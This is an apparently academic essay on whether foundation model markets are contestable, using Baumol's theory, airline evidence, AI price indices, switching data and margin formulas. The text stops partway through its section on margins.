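# Measuring contestability in foundation model markets: prices, entry and switching costs

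## Contestable markets and how AI models are sold

A contestable market is one in which the threat of entry keeps prices near cost, even if few firms are in it. The economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed the idea in a 1982 book, and economists, regulators and courts have argued over it since. It matters for foundation models, the large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses, because a handful of companies sell the most capable ones. If an outsider could enter cheaply and take their customers, the small number of sellers would matter little. Otherwise, those sellers can keep prices above cost, and they have more freedom to decide how much to spend on things customers do not directly pay for, such as safety.

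Several indicators might help tell the two cases apart: how fast prices fall, how wide margins are, how much entry costs, how close new developers come to the leaders on benchmarks, how readily customers switch, and how heavily everyone depends on a few cloud companies. Most of these numbers fit more than one kind of market, so interpreting them requires setting out the theory first.

### Free entry and costless exit

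*Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982) calls a market contestable when entry is absolutely free and exit is absolutely costless. Entry can be free in this sense even if it costs money, as long as the entrant has the same technology as the incumbent, buyers think its product is just as good, and it can sensibly estimate its profits from the incumbent's pre-entry prices. Exit is costless when a departing firm recovers what it spent to enter, apart from ordinary wear. Money it cannot recover is a sunk cost, which is different from a fixed cost. A firm that rents servers by the month pays the same rent whether it has one customer or a million, so the rent is fixed, but it is not sunk because it ends when the firm returns the servers.

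Suppose one firm runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and sells access to it. Sellers bill by the token, a unit of text of about three quarters of an English word. The firm pays $400,000 a month to rent servers, plus $1 for each million tokens it serves. Customers buy 200 billion tokens a month and, for simplicity, would buy the same amount at any of the prices below. The average cost is therefore $3 per million tokens, of which $2 is rent. The firm charges $5 and makes a profit of $400,000 a month.

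An entrant downloads the same model, rents the same kind of servers and charges $4.50 per million tokens. Every customer switches, and the entrant makes $1.50 per million tokens, or $300,000 in its first month. When the incumbent cuts its price to $3, the entrant cancels its rental and leaves with the $300,000. Undercutting a profitable incumbent and leaving without loss when it responds is called hit-and-run entry. This is profitable whenever the incumbent charges more than $3, so an incumbent that wants to keep its customers has to charge $3 from the beginning. The incumbent is still a monopolist, but it earns no more than a normal return, even if no one ever enters.

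Now suppose that the entrant must spend $900,000 before its first sale, on adapting its software to the model, passing customers' security reviews and persuading them to try it. None of that has any resale value. The month's raid still brings in $300,000, so the entrant would end $600,000 worse off. It stays out, and the incumbent goes on charging $5. In general, write *c* for average cost, *S* for the sunk cost, *Q* for monthly sales and *T* for the number of months before the incumbent responds. A raid just below the price *p* pays only if (*p* − *c*) × *Q* × *T* is greater than *S*, so the highest price the incumbent can charge without inviting entry is

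*p* = *c* + *S* / (*Q* × *T*)

That price is $7.50 with a one-month response, assuming customers would accept it. It falls to $4.50 with a three-month response and about $3.38 with a one-year response.

Baumol drew several conclusions for the case where *S* is zero. Economic profit is zero, because any profit would attract an entrant that could undercut the existing firms. No firm is wasteful, because an entrant without the waste could undercut it. When two or more firms sell a product, its price must equal marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. If the price were higher, an entrant could take all of firm A's customers and a few of firm B's, and the profit on the additional units would let it charge slightly less than the existing firms.

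This last requirement does not apply to a lone seller. In the example above, marginal cost is $1 and the contestable price is $3, because a price of $1 would not cover the rent on the servers. The margin (price minus marginal cost, as a share of price) is therefore 67 percent in a perfectly contestable market. A margin of that size is not proof of market power in this case.

Entry is not always good for society, even in the theory. Baumol worked through a market with growing demand and capacity that is cheaper to build in bulk. Suppose capacity for 100 units costs $100 and capacity for 200 costs $150. Demand is 100 units now and 200 so much later that it doesn't make sense to build everything at once, so the incumbent builds capacity for 100 now and another 100 later. To cover its costs and keep out a rival that builds for 100 units once and sells that amount in both periods, the incumbent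 must charge at least $1 a unit in the later period. But a newcomer that builds for 200 units then pays only 75 cents a unit. It can take the whole market, which wastes resources by leaving the incumbent's first plant idle.

### The quarrel over airlines

William Shepherd, a University of Michigan economist who had earlier advised the Justice Department on antitrust, was an early and persistent critic of contestability theory. In *Concepts of Competition and Efficient Policy in the Telecommunications Sector*, he objected mainly to the assumption that an incumbent won't retaliate against an entrant. He argued that a real monopolist matches the entrant's price or undercuts it for a while, and that potential entrants stay away because they expect this. He compared the assumption of no retaliation to starting a study of aeronautics by supposing that objects fall upward. He also thought that potential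 entrants matter little compared with actual rivals. By his reckoning, a firm with an even chance of entering and winning 8 percent of a market counts about as much as a firm that already has 4 percent and is trying to double it.

Over a decade later, Shepherd (1995) still held in *Contestability vs. Competition* that the theory's assumptions were extremely strict and that two of them conflicted. He had already pointed out the conflict in 1984. An incumbent will almost certainly respond to an entrant big enough to take the whole market, and any entrant too small to provoke a response is also too small to discipline the incumbent.

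In terms of the formula, Shepherd's complaint is that *T* is short. If *T* is short enough, the incumbent can price well above cost even when the sunk cost is trivial. In the example, if *S* is $1,000 and the incumbent can respond within an hour, it can still charge about $6.60 for something that costs $3. Early reviewers worried about this fragility. Amavilah's (2012) summary of their reactions, *Baumol, Panzar, and Willig's Theory of Contestable Markets and Industry Structure*, reports William Brock's point that perfect competition is the sturdier model because outcomes converge on it as the number of firms grows, while there is no such path to contestability. Reviewers also doubted that fixed and sunk costs can be separated as cleanly in practice as in theory.

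Airlines were the natural test of the theory because the United States had freed them to choose routes and fares, and the sunk cost of trying a route looked small, since a carrier that gives one up can fly the aircraft somewhere else. Shepherd found the result unimpressive because many routes still had only one or two carriers, and carriers with higher shares of a route charged wider margins. *Sunk costs, contestability and airline monopoly power*, an article in the *Review of Industrial Organization*, reported little evidence that the level of sunk costs influenced fares on monopoly routes. The potential entrant's own costs and its reputation for cutting prices did seem to influence them.

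The best evidence on the threat of entry itself came later, from *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2005), which followed the expansion of Southwest Airlines, a low-fare carrier, from 1993 to 2004. When Southwest opened at a new airport, it did not immediately fly from there to every other city it served. But once it operated at both ends of a route, it had an 18.5 percent chance of starting to fly that route in the next quarter, about seventy times the chance when it operated at only one end. Incumbents could therefore anticipate its entry. Across 704 threatened routes, their fares were 17 percent below the earlier level by the time Southwest operated at both ends, before it began flying between them. After it began, the gap widened to 21 percent and eventually to 29 percent.

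So more than half of the effect on fares came from the threat alone, which partly supports Baumol. In a perfectly contestable market, fares would not have fallen further when Southwest arrived, and they would have been lower to begin with, since other airlines were already free to fly those routes. The incumbents were also not passive, since they cut fares before Southwest entered. It is unclear whether they meant to keep Southwest out. Goolsbee and Syverson found at best weak evidence that incumbents added capacity. On routes where Southwest was certain to enter, incumbents seemed not to cut fares sharply in advance, but the sample was too small to be sure.

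Baumol answered such doubts by calling perfect contestability a benchmark that real markets rarely if ever reach. He guessed that outcomes change gradually, without sharp breaks, as markets depart from it. The example above suggests that he was right if incumbents are slow to respond and wrong if they respond quickly. Baumol and Willig (1986) later made more modest claims in *Contestability*, writing that the analysis had served to justify deregulation in some special situations and had elsewhere supplied tools for regulating market power. Contestability comes in degrees, and *S* / (*Q* × *T*) is one way to measure it.

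Sunk costs don't protect an incumbent if an entrant can sign enough customers before it enters. Stefanadis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued that the crucial test is the cost of arranging these contracts. If the entrant in the example can sign customers for four months at $4.50 before it spends its $900,000, it earns $1.2 million whatever the incumbent does next. Contracts can also protect the incumbent if it signs the customers first.

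An AI developer could respond to an entrant within minutes by changing the prices on its website. Yet in the records assembled by Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, developers of closed models (models sold only as a service, by the developer or by firms it licenses) changed a version's posted price in under 5 percent of the months in which it was available. This is weak evidence that incumbents respond slowly, because they may not have been forced to change their prices, and they can also respond by releasing a new version at a new price.

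### Why counting the sellers does not settle it

Antitrust agencies usually begin by measuring concentration. The common measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. The monopolist in the example above scores 10,000 both when it charges $3 and when it can charge $7.50. The difference in price comes from a cost that falls on firms outside the market, which the index does not measure.

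Baumol went further and argued that a high concentration index, along with a history of no entry, may be a sign "of virtue, not of vice": the incumbent has kept others out by charging a price nobody could beat. The number of firms depends largely on costs. If a plant is cheapest to run at 10,000 units a year and customers want 50,000, the efficient number of firms is five, and a contestable market will end up with five. Whether the efficient number for frontier AI is one is a separate dispute. The number of American airlines fell by more than half after deregulation, but Bailey (1992), in *Airline Deregulation*, judged that competition among them had, if anything, increased. She had worked on the theory with Baumol, so she was hardly neutral, but the example does show that the number of firms and the competition among them can move in opposite directions.

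Stefanadis notes that contestability is among the favourite arguments of incumbent monopolists in antitrust cases, so the claim needs evidence of its own. High turnover among the market leaders is sometimes offered as that evidence. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Zhang and colleagues find that the ten largest versions take 88 percent of paid revenue in a typical week, but a frontier version (which they define as one in the top tenth by capability when it appears) loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period. If the same few developers keep swapping places, however, the turnover reflects rivalry among existing firms, and newcomers may still be unable to enter. During 2025 the top developer on OpenRouter was at different times Anthropic, Google and xAI. Only xAI, founded in 2023, was new, and it had far more money than most newcomers can raise.

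### From the chip to the customer

Contestability can also differ between stages of an industry, and the supply chain for AI models has many. Chip designers such as Nvidia sell the processors. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, buy them in bulk and rent them out. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models on them. Hosting firms run finished models and answer customers' requests. Resellers give customers one connection and pass their requests on to many hosts. Application makers, such as those behind the coding tools Cursor and Cline, build products around one or more models, and the customer is at the end of the chain. Several companies operate at more than one stage. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computers, trains the Gemini models and runs its own consumer app.

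Who may host a model depends on whether it is closed or open-weight. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how both kinds are sold. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it and on what terms. Anthropic sells its Claude models on its own platform and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and, since late 2025, Microsoft. OpenAI sold its closed models directly and through Azure, and Google offered Gemini only on its own cloud. Any firm with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, such as those from DeepSeek or Meta, and specialists such as Together AI, Groq and Cerebras compete to run these models faster or more cheaply than the clouds do.

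Entry in 2025 was mostly in open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of hosting firms rose from 27 to 90 over the year, with more than twenty of them offering some of the same models. The number of developers rose from 43 to 85, but most of the new ones released open-weight models, and the number of closed-model developers stayed about the same.

Hosting an open-weight model comes fairly close to Baumol's conditions, because the entrant sells the same model as the incumbent on machines it can rent and give back. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at its date, is further from them, because a firm can recover the money spent on a training run only by selling the resulting model. In between, a firm can train an open-weight model further for a particular task, or train a small model to imitate the answers of a large one (distillation).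 Either way, it avoids much of the cost of starting from nothing.

### Three ways of paying

Most of the data concern models sold through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and the seller bills for them. The seller charges separately for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model generates. Output tokens cost more because the model produces them step by step. Some models also bill for reasoning tokens, the intermediate working they generate before an answer, and most sellers discount cached input, which they have already processed. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a request with 10,000 tokens in and 1,000 out costs 4.5 cents. The buyer owes nothing further and can send the next request to another seller. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures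 that companies' spending on API access rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year.

With a subscription, the customer instead pays a flat monthly fee per person for a chat assistant or a coding tool, and extra requests within the usage limits cost nothing. There is no price per token to compare, and the seller can in effect cut its price by loosening the limits without changing the fee.

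Large customers often negotiate committed-spending contracts, in which they agree to spend a minimum sum with a supplier in exchange for a discount that is usually confidential. A customer that finds a better model halfway through the contract still owes the rest of the minimum, so an entrant has to beat the incumbent's price by enough to cover the remaining commitment. Published list prices may also stay the same while the prices large customers pay fall. An indicator computed from list prices does not capture either effect.

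### Who sees what

The richest public data come from OpenRouter, a reseller that gives application developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Developers can switch models by editing one line of code. OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5 percent and publishes how many tokens each model handles. Zhang and colleagues found that its traffic rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. They calculated each version's revenue by multiplying its tokens by posted prices. This method is more reliable here than it would be almost anywhere else, because OpenRouter's buyers pay the posted prices.

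OpenRouter's users don't represent the whole market. Fradkin (2025) notes in *Demand for LLMs* that the data include no consumer use through apps such as ChatGPT and no visible traffic from Cursor, and that they lean heavily towards programming and role-play with invented characters. Large companies with negotiated contracts are also missing. People who sign up to a service built for switching are likely to switch more than most, so the data probably overstate how quickly a large company would leave its supplier. For consumer apps, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the data may instead understate how quickly users change models. A developer usually moves its own app's users to a new model on the day of release, so the old model loses traffic there at least as fast as on OpenRouter.

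Usage records from Microsoft Azure fill part of the gap, since they cover firms buying from a major cloud. Demirer and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, had access to the records in aggregated form, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The records also cover only Azure, so a firm that ran an OpenAI model on Azure and a Claude model on Amazon's cloud would appear to use one model. They will therefore tend to understate multi-homing, the use of several suppliers' models at the same time.

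Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation, runs each widely available model through the same tests and publishes the scores with list prices, speed and response time. It does not observe sales or discounts. It also rescales its overall index whenever it revises the tests, so Zhang and colleagues built their own capability measure from the underlying scores. Without such a correction, anyone comparing index values from different years may mistake a change of scale for a change in the models. Epoch AI, a research group, is most useful on the supply side, with databases of models, the computing power used to train them and the likely cost of training. For most frontier models, those costs are outside estimates based on clues about hardware and training time, and the error can be large.

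Payment records and company filings are two further sources. Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards, can see which of its customers pay which AI suppliers. Its data cover subscriptions as well as API use, but only for American businesses that chose Ramp, and they do not show the number of tokens bought or their price. A company that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud appears as a customer of Amazon. Company filings are the most reliable of all these sources on totals, because auditors check them, but they are the least detailed. The cloud companies report revenue for whole divisions, which combine sales of model access with storage, databases and other services. No developer discloses how much of its development spending went into a particular version, as Zhang and colleagues found when they tried to calculate the return on one.

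The table's predictions are for the two extremes, and actual markets will fall somewhere between them. A single row can also be misleading. Even a monopolist facing no threat of entry will usually lower its price when its costs fall, so the price row means little without cost measurements.

| Indicator | In a contestable market | In an uncontestable market |
|---|---|---|
| Price declines | Prices follow costs down closely, and fall when entry merely becomes likely | Prices lag behind costs, and drop mainly after a rival has actually arrived |
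| Margins | Wide enough to cover fixed costs, with no lasting profit beyond a normal return | Wider than fixed costs require, for years at a time |
| Cost of entry | Mostly recoverable: rented machines, reusable software, models free to download | Largely sunk before the first sale |
| Benchmark parity of entrants | New developers reach the leaders' level soon, at a cost their sales can repay | The gap persists, or only firms with very large outside funding close it |
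| Customer switching | Customers move soon after a better or cheaper model appears | Customers stay with a supplier that others have clearly beaten |
| Switching costs | Small next to the savings from moving | Larger than any discount an entrant could afford |
| Cloud dependence | Several clouds offer newcomers the same terms as established developers | A few clouds control access to computing power or customers, and favour developers they have invested in |

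## Falling prices and what causes them

Estimates of how fast AI prices fall range from 7 percent to about 97 percent a year, even though they cover overlapping periods and many of the same models. They differ mainly because researchers hold different things fixed; bad data explain little of the gap. What they hold fixed determines whether a new model that is better and cheaper than the old ones counts as a price cut or is left out of the calculation.

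### Four measures of one small market

The invented market below has two versions on sale in the first year and four in the second. Capability is a test score out of 100, and prices are per million tokens.

| Version | Capability | Price, year 1 | Tokens sold, year 1 | Price, year 2 | Tokens sold, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $4 | 90 billion | $5 | 20 billion |
| B | 40 | $2 | 10 billion | $1 | 10 billion |
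| C | 80 | not on sale | none | $4 | 100 billion |
| D | 60 | not on sale | none | $1 | 70 billion |

The crudest measure of price change is the list price of one model version, and the result depends on which version the researcher follows. A researcher following version A would report a 25 percent rise because its developer ended a launch discount, while one following version B would report a 50 percent fall.

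A matched-model index averages the price changes of every version on sale in both periods. A's price rose to 1.25 times its old level and B's fell to half. The usual average is geometric, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out, which gives √(1.25 × 0.5) = 0.79, a fall of 21 percent. But A sold nine times as many tokens as B in the first year, and weighting each change by first-year tokens gives 1.25^0.9 × 0.5^0.1 = 1.14, a rise of 14 percent. Both calculations exclude C and D because they have no first-year price.

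A hedonic index holds capability fixed instead. The researcher fits a line through the prices and capabilities of all the versions on sale, with one slope for capability and a separate level for each period. The drop in the level is the fall in price at constant capability. In logarithms, which turn ratios into differences, it works out as

change in ln *p* at fixed capability = change in average ln *p* − *β* × change in average capability

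where *β* is the slope. In this market the best-fitting line has the price double with every 20 points of capability. The average price of the versions on sale (geometric again) falls from $2.83 to $2.11, while their average capability rises from 50 to 60. Ten more points are worth a price 41 percent higher, so at first-year rates a buyer would expect to pay $4.00 for the capability that sells for $2.11 a year later. That is a fall of 47 percent.

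Some researchers hold capability fixed more simply, by finding the cheapest version that reaches a given score. For example, the cheapest version that reaches a score of 60 costs $4 in the first year and $1 in the second.

The last measure is the average price paid, which is total spending divided by total tokens, with no adjustment for quality. It falls from $3.80 to $2.90. Customers could have saved far more by moving to D, which is as capable as A and costs a fifth as much, but the most popular choice in the second year is C, which costs what A used to cost.

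| Measure | Change from year 1 to year 2 |
|---|---|
| List price of A | +25% |
| Matched-model index, weighted by tokens | +14% |
| Matched-model index, unweighted | −21% |
| Average price paid | −24% |
| Hedonic index | −47% |
| Cheapest version scoring at least 60 | −75% |

### Old versions keep their prices

The measures diverge in much the same way on real data. Zhang and colleagues compared them for versions sold on OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026. Their hedonic index weights each version by its tokens and also holds fixed its speed, its context window (how much text the model can take in at once) and a few other features. It fell 71 percent a year, so the price of a fixed capability halved in under seven months. The matched-model index fell only 14 percent a year when every version counted equally, and rose about 11 percent a year when popular versions counted for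 more. The average price paid fell 17 percent a year.

Price increases for two popular versions explain the rise. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash in August 2026, both after a promotional launch price had attracted customers. Otherwise list prices hardly moved. Developers changed them in 3.5 percent of version-weeks (one version on sale for one week), and increases were as common as cuts for versions with many customers.

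Zhang and colleagues conclude that prices fall through new versions, not price cuts. When a developer releases a model with more capability per dollar, customers move to it, and the old version keeps its price but loses its sales. They offer a reason for the lack of cuts, using a model of the market in which every customer adopts a version at its launch price and reconsiders only occasionally. A price cut late in a version's short life therefore wins back few customers.

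*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found the same pattern in a broader set of list prices, covering 3,208 models from 86 providers. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 7 percent a year and the hedonic index fell 40 percent a year, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 percent. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7 percent a year, so the whole quality-adjusted fall came from rising capability. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the matched-model method to price software in its consumer price index, and that method would miss most of the fall.

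The fall also came in steps. February, May and September 2025 accounted for 63 percent of it, and in each of those months the versions already on sale changed Zhu's index by 0.2 percent or less. Between January and July 2026 the index did not fall.

When economists describe this as prices falling "through entry", they mean the entry of new products, whereas the theory of contestable markets is about the entry of firms. Zhu attributes 43 percent of the September fall to GPT-5 nano and 21 percent to GPT-5 mini, and 66 percent of the May fall to GPT-4.1 nano and 33 percent to GPT-4.1 mini. All four models came from OpenAI, the best-known incumbent. A relative newcomer made the largest contribution only in February, when DeepSeek-R1 accounted for 34 percent, followed by OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI may have released small, cheap models because rivals were pressing it, but we cannot tell that from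 an index.

### Why the published rates differ

Some widely quoted figures are much larger than Zhang's or Zhu's. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In its main example, a reasoning model that OpenAI released on January 31, 2025 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. Demirer and colleagues tracked the lowest list price for input tokens among model versions of similar intelligence. For models in the class of GPT-4, the most capable of 2023, that price fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years.

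| Source | What the estimate follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Hedonic index, every model counted equally | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% (1.7-fold) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hedonic index, weighted by tokens | February 2024 to October 2026 | 71% (3.4-fold) |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | Since 2023 | 92% (13-fold) |
| Demirer and colleagues | Cheapest version at GPT-4's level | About two years from 2023 | 97% (32-fold) |

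The two largest figures track the price of the cheapest option. That minimum drops as soon as one cheaper version appears, whether or not anyone buys it, while a hedonic index also includes the expensive versions that stay on sale. This difference cannot fully explain why the two figures are so large, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability and found that the price fell by only 37 or 57 percent a year, depending on the level.

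The measured rate of price decline also depends on the benchmark. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Estimates can differ even between two mathematics tests. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 and 3.2-fold on AIME 2024.

The measured rate of price decline depends systematically on the period chosen. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a performance level falls 75-fold a year just after some model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. A study that starts with the best capability of its day, as Demirer and colleagues did with GPT-4, therefore includes the period of fastest decline. Short windows are also sensitive to single months. If Zhu's window starts one month later, after the February 2025 drop, the annual fall shrinks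 from 40 to 35 percent.

Differences in weighting probably explain much of the gap between Zhu's and Zhang's estimates. Zhu had usage figures for 56 models in 2025, and their quality-adjusted (hedonic) prices fell 86 percent a year when the models were weighted equally and 95 percent when they were weighted by token usage. Customers were evidently moving towards the models whose prices, adjusted for quality, were falling fastest.

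The capability scale is less reliable than it looks. Zhu built a scale from 64 benchmarks, ten of which link older models to newer ones. Six of the ten behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if developers had trained newer models on the questions. Dropping the six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it cut the estimated annual price fall from 40 to 29 percent with Zhu's preferred method, and from 59 to 32 percent with a method that treats the capability estimates as exact. A hedonic index depends on how far apart models are on the scale, not just their order, so scales that rank models almost identically can give very different rates of price decline.

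An earlier version of Zhu's paper put the fall in prices at 52 percent a year. That estimate included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones, and the change of source looked like a fall in price.

### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

Customers want finished tasks, and the cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens used. Suppose a model charges $10 per million output tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, so the answer costs one cent. If a newer reasoning model charges $2 per million but uses 20,000 tokens on the same question, its answer costs four cents, which is four times as much even though the token price is 80 percent lower.

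Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance was falling, while the price of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Customers content with last year's quality therefore pay less each year, but those who want the best models may pay much more.

Roodman and Bye's 13-fold figure already allows for this because it measures cost per question, including all the tokens the model uses. But the questions come from benchmarks, which they call an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. Zhu tried to build a hedonic index of the price per completed task but could not establish whether that price was rising or falling. Two of the three versions rose and one fell, and the margin of error of each included zero. The main problem was that Artificial Analysis had measured tokens per task only once,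 in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month.

Token prices can mislead about entrants for the same reason. If a new developer charges half as much per token as the incumbent but needs three times as many tokens for the same task, the task costs 50% more with the new developer.

### A monopolist cuts its price too

Even a perfect measure of how fast prices fall would not show why they fall. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, before "competition and technological improvement" bring the price down. Of these two causes, only competition bears on contestability.

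Take a firm with no rivals and no prospect of any. It earns revenue *R*(*Q*) from selling *Q* tokens, and each token costs it *c*. At the old cost *c*₁ its most profitable quantity is *Q*₁. When the cost drops to *c*₂, the best quantity becomes *Q*₂. Since each quantity is best at its own cost,

*R*(*Q*₁) − *c*₁*Q*₁ ≥ *R*(*Q*₂) − *c*₁*Q*₂

*R*(*Q*₂) − *c*₂*Q*₂ ≥ *R*(*Q*₁) − *c*₂*Q*₁

Adding the two lines cancels the revenues and leaves

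(*c*₁ − *c*₂)(*Q*₂ − *Q*₁) ≥ 0

The first bracket is positive, so *Q*₂ is at least as large as *Q*₁. Customers buy more only at a lower price, so the monopolist's price falls or stays the same. This holds for any ordinary demand curve.

How far it falls depends on the curve. The monopolist picks the price *p* that maximises (*p* − *c*) × *Q*(*p*). If customers always cut their purchases by *e* percent when the price rises by one percent, with *e* greater than one, the best price is

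*p* = *c* × *e* / (*e* − 1)

With *e* equal to 2, the price is twice the cost, so both fall by the same percentage. If demand is instead a straight line that reaches zero at a price *a*, the most profitable price is (*a* + *c*) / 2, and customers get only half of each dollar saved. The table applies both rules, with *a* set at $3, to a cost that falls from $1.00 to $0.29. It leaves out fixed costs, so the contestable price equals *c*.

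| | Contestable market | Monopoly, *e* = 2 | Monopoly, straight-line demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price before | $1.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Price after | $0.29 | $0.58 | $1.65 |
| Fall | 71% | 71% | 18% |

So a 71 percent fall would occur in a contestable market, but also under a secure monopolist whose customers responded to price in one common way. A slow fall is equally inconclusive unless we know the shape of the demand curve and how fast costs are dropping. The first two columns differ in the margin, meaning the level of price relative to cost.

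Zhu cites research by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, who found that quality-adjusted microprocessor prices kept falling after the list prices of existing chips had mostly stopped changing. Intel dominated the market at the time.

Cheaper hardware alone probably cannot explain the fall in AI prices, which Roodman and Bye estimate to be six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing itself. Other possible causes are thinner margins, subsidies, and more efficient models and software, which lower costs for monopolists and competitors alike. Zhu warns that list prices may be far from cost where developers subsidise them, and that prices that fall because investors are covering the losses will rise again if the investors stop.

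The price of a given level of performance tends to fall fastest just after a model first reaches it, but the cause is similarly ambiguous. This could happen because rivals quickly compete away the first developer's premium, or because the first model to reach that level is large and inefficient and engineers then learn to match it with a small one.

### What rivals did when DeepSeek arrived

To separate the effect of competition on prices from that of cheaper computing, a researcher needs a moment when competition changes and costs do not. Goolsbee and Syverson could study the moments when Southwest began to threaten entry on a route, because the cost of flying it stayed about the same. The closest equivalent for AI models is January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek was selling its new V3 and R1 models at about a tenth of the incumbents' prices. Computing is no cheaper a week after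 such a release than a week before, so a sudden round of price cuts would have been good evidence that incumbents were responding to competition.

There was no round of price cuts on existing versions in early 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested whether, in the eight weeks from January 20 to March 16, prices changed more for versions that had been more expensive relative to V3. The estimated shift was 0.028 log points for each log point of the earlier gap. On that estimate, the price of a version that had cost ten times as much as V3 moved by less than 7 percent. In Zhu's data, the hedonic index fell by about 14 percent in February 2025, but versions already on sale contributed almost nothing to the fall.

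The incumbents' failure to react to DeepSeek, a much cheaper rival, is weak evidence of market power, because their list prices do not follow costs either. Zhang and colleagues built a rough measure of serving costs from the lowest price at which independent hosts were selling other developers' models of similar size in the same week. It predicted price differences between versions quite well, but not changes in the price of any one version over time. Both a monopolist and a competitor should lower their prices when costs fall, but these sellers did not do so for versions already on the market. Their failure to react to DeepSeek looks more like a habit of leaving a version's price alone.

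If so, any response would appear in the price of the next version. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, eleven days after Zhang's window opens, and Zhu attributes 13 percent of the February fall to it. OpenAI could not have built the model in those eleven days, but it could have changed the price it had planned. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did without knowing what OpenAI meant to charge before DeepSeek's release.

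Studying more releases doesn't help much, because they come too often. Each of the four flagship versions that Zhang and colleagues examined faced between 48 and 74 releases of comparable or better rivals over its life, more than one every two weeks. A before-and-after comparison needs a quiet period beforehand, and this market has almost none. Southwest's rivals, by contrast, had usually flown a route for months or years before Southwest entered it.

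Open-weight models offer a better chance to separate the effect of competition on prices from that of falling costs. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts changed the price of an open-weight model in 5.5 percent of weeks, compared with 1.8 percent for closed models. When weeks were weighted by use, the figures were 10.5 and 0.9 percent. Open-weight prices also fell gradually on average, while most closed versions never changed from their launch price. Open-weight hosting is the part of the market closest to Baumol's conditions, and its prices move much as his theory predicts. Falling costs could still be part of the reason. But hosts of the same model run it on broadly similar chips, so a researcher could compare their prices just before and just after another host starts selling it. Prices for individual hosts are available from April 2025, which is enough data to try this.

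## Margins and pricing power

Prices can fall both in a contestable market and under a secure monopoly, but margins should differ between the two. Outsiders don't know what it costs OpenAI or Anthropic to serve a token, so they have to infer the margin. Some researchers infer it from how customers respond to prices, and others from what competing hosts charge for open-weight models.

### From customers' responses to a margin

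The *e* in the monopolist's pricing rule is the size of the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. To see where the rule comes from, suppose a seller raises its price *p* by one percent. It collects 0.01 × *p* × *Q* more from the customers who stay, but it loses *e* percent of its sales, and each lost unit would have earned it *p* − *c*. At the most profitable price the gain and the loss are equal:

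0.01 × *p* × *Q* = 0.01 × *e* × *Q* × (*p* − *c*)

which gives the same rule, written as a margin:

(*p* − *c*) / *p* = 1 / *e*

If a seller pays $3 to serve a million tokens and faces a demand elasticity of 2.5, the Lerner formula gives a margin of 40 percent and a price of $5. If it sells 100 billion tokens a month at that price, it makes $200,000 before fixed costs. At $5.50 it would sell about 79 billion tokens and make $197,000, and at $4.50 it would sell about 130 billion and make $195,000.

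The elasticity in the formula, *e*, is the one a single seller faces. Customers might switch away from a seller that raised its price alone, even if they would hardly use less AI when every price went up. Where entrants can undercut any seller that charges more than cost, *e* is very large and the margin is close to zero, apart from what a lone seller needs to cover its fixed costs.

The formula only works if *e* is greater than one. With an elasticity of 0.7, a 10 percent price rise cuts the seller's sales by about 6 percent, so its revenue rises by about 3 percent while its serving costs fall. The seller should keep raising the price until customers become more sensitive. A measured elasticity below one therefore means either that the seller is deliberately charging less than it profitably could or that the measurement has missed something.

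### The equation of Zhang and colleagues

AI developers sell several versions at once and rarely change a version's price after launch. Zhang and colleagues adapted the formula to this. In their model a developer sets launch prices once, taking rivals' prices as given, to earn the most over the versions' lives:

(*p* − *MC*) / *p* = 1 / [*λ*(1 − *S*) + *ε*]

*MC* is marginal cost. *λ* measures how readily customers move between versions when relative prices change. A version with a tiny share loses about *λ* percent of that share when its price rises by one percent. *S* is the developer's share of the market across all its versions, and it matters because some customers who leave one version move to another from the same developer, which keeps their business. *ε* is the percentage by which the customers who stay reduce their use when the price rises by one percent. The whole denominator corresponds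 to *e*.

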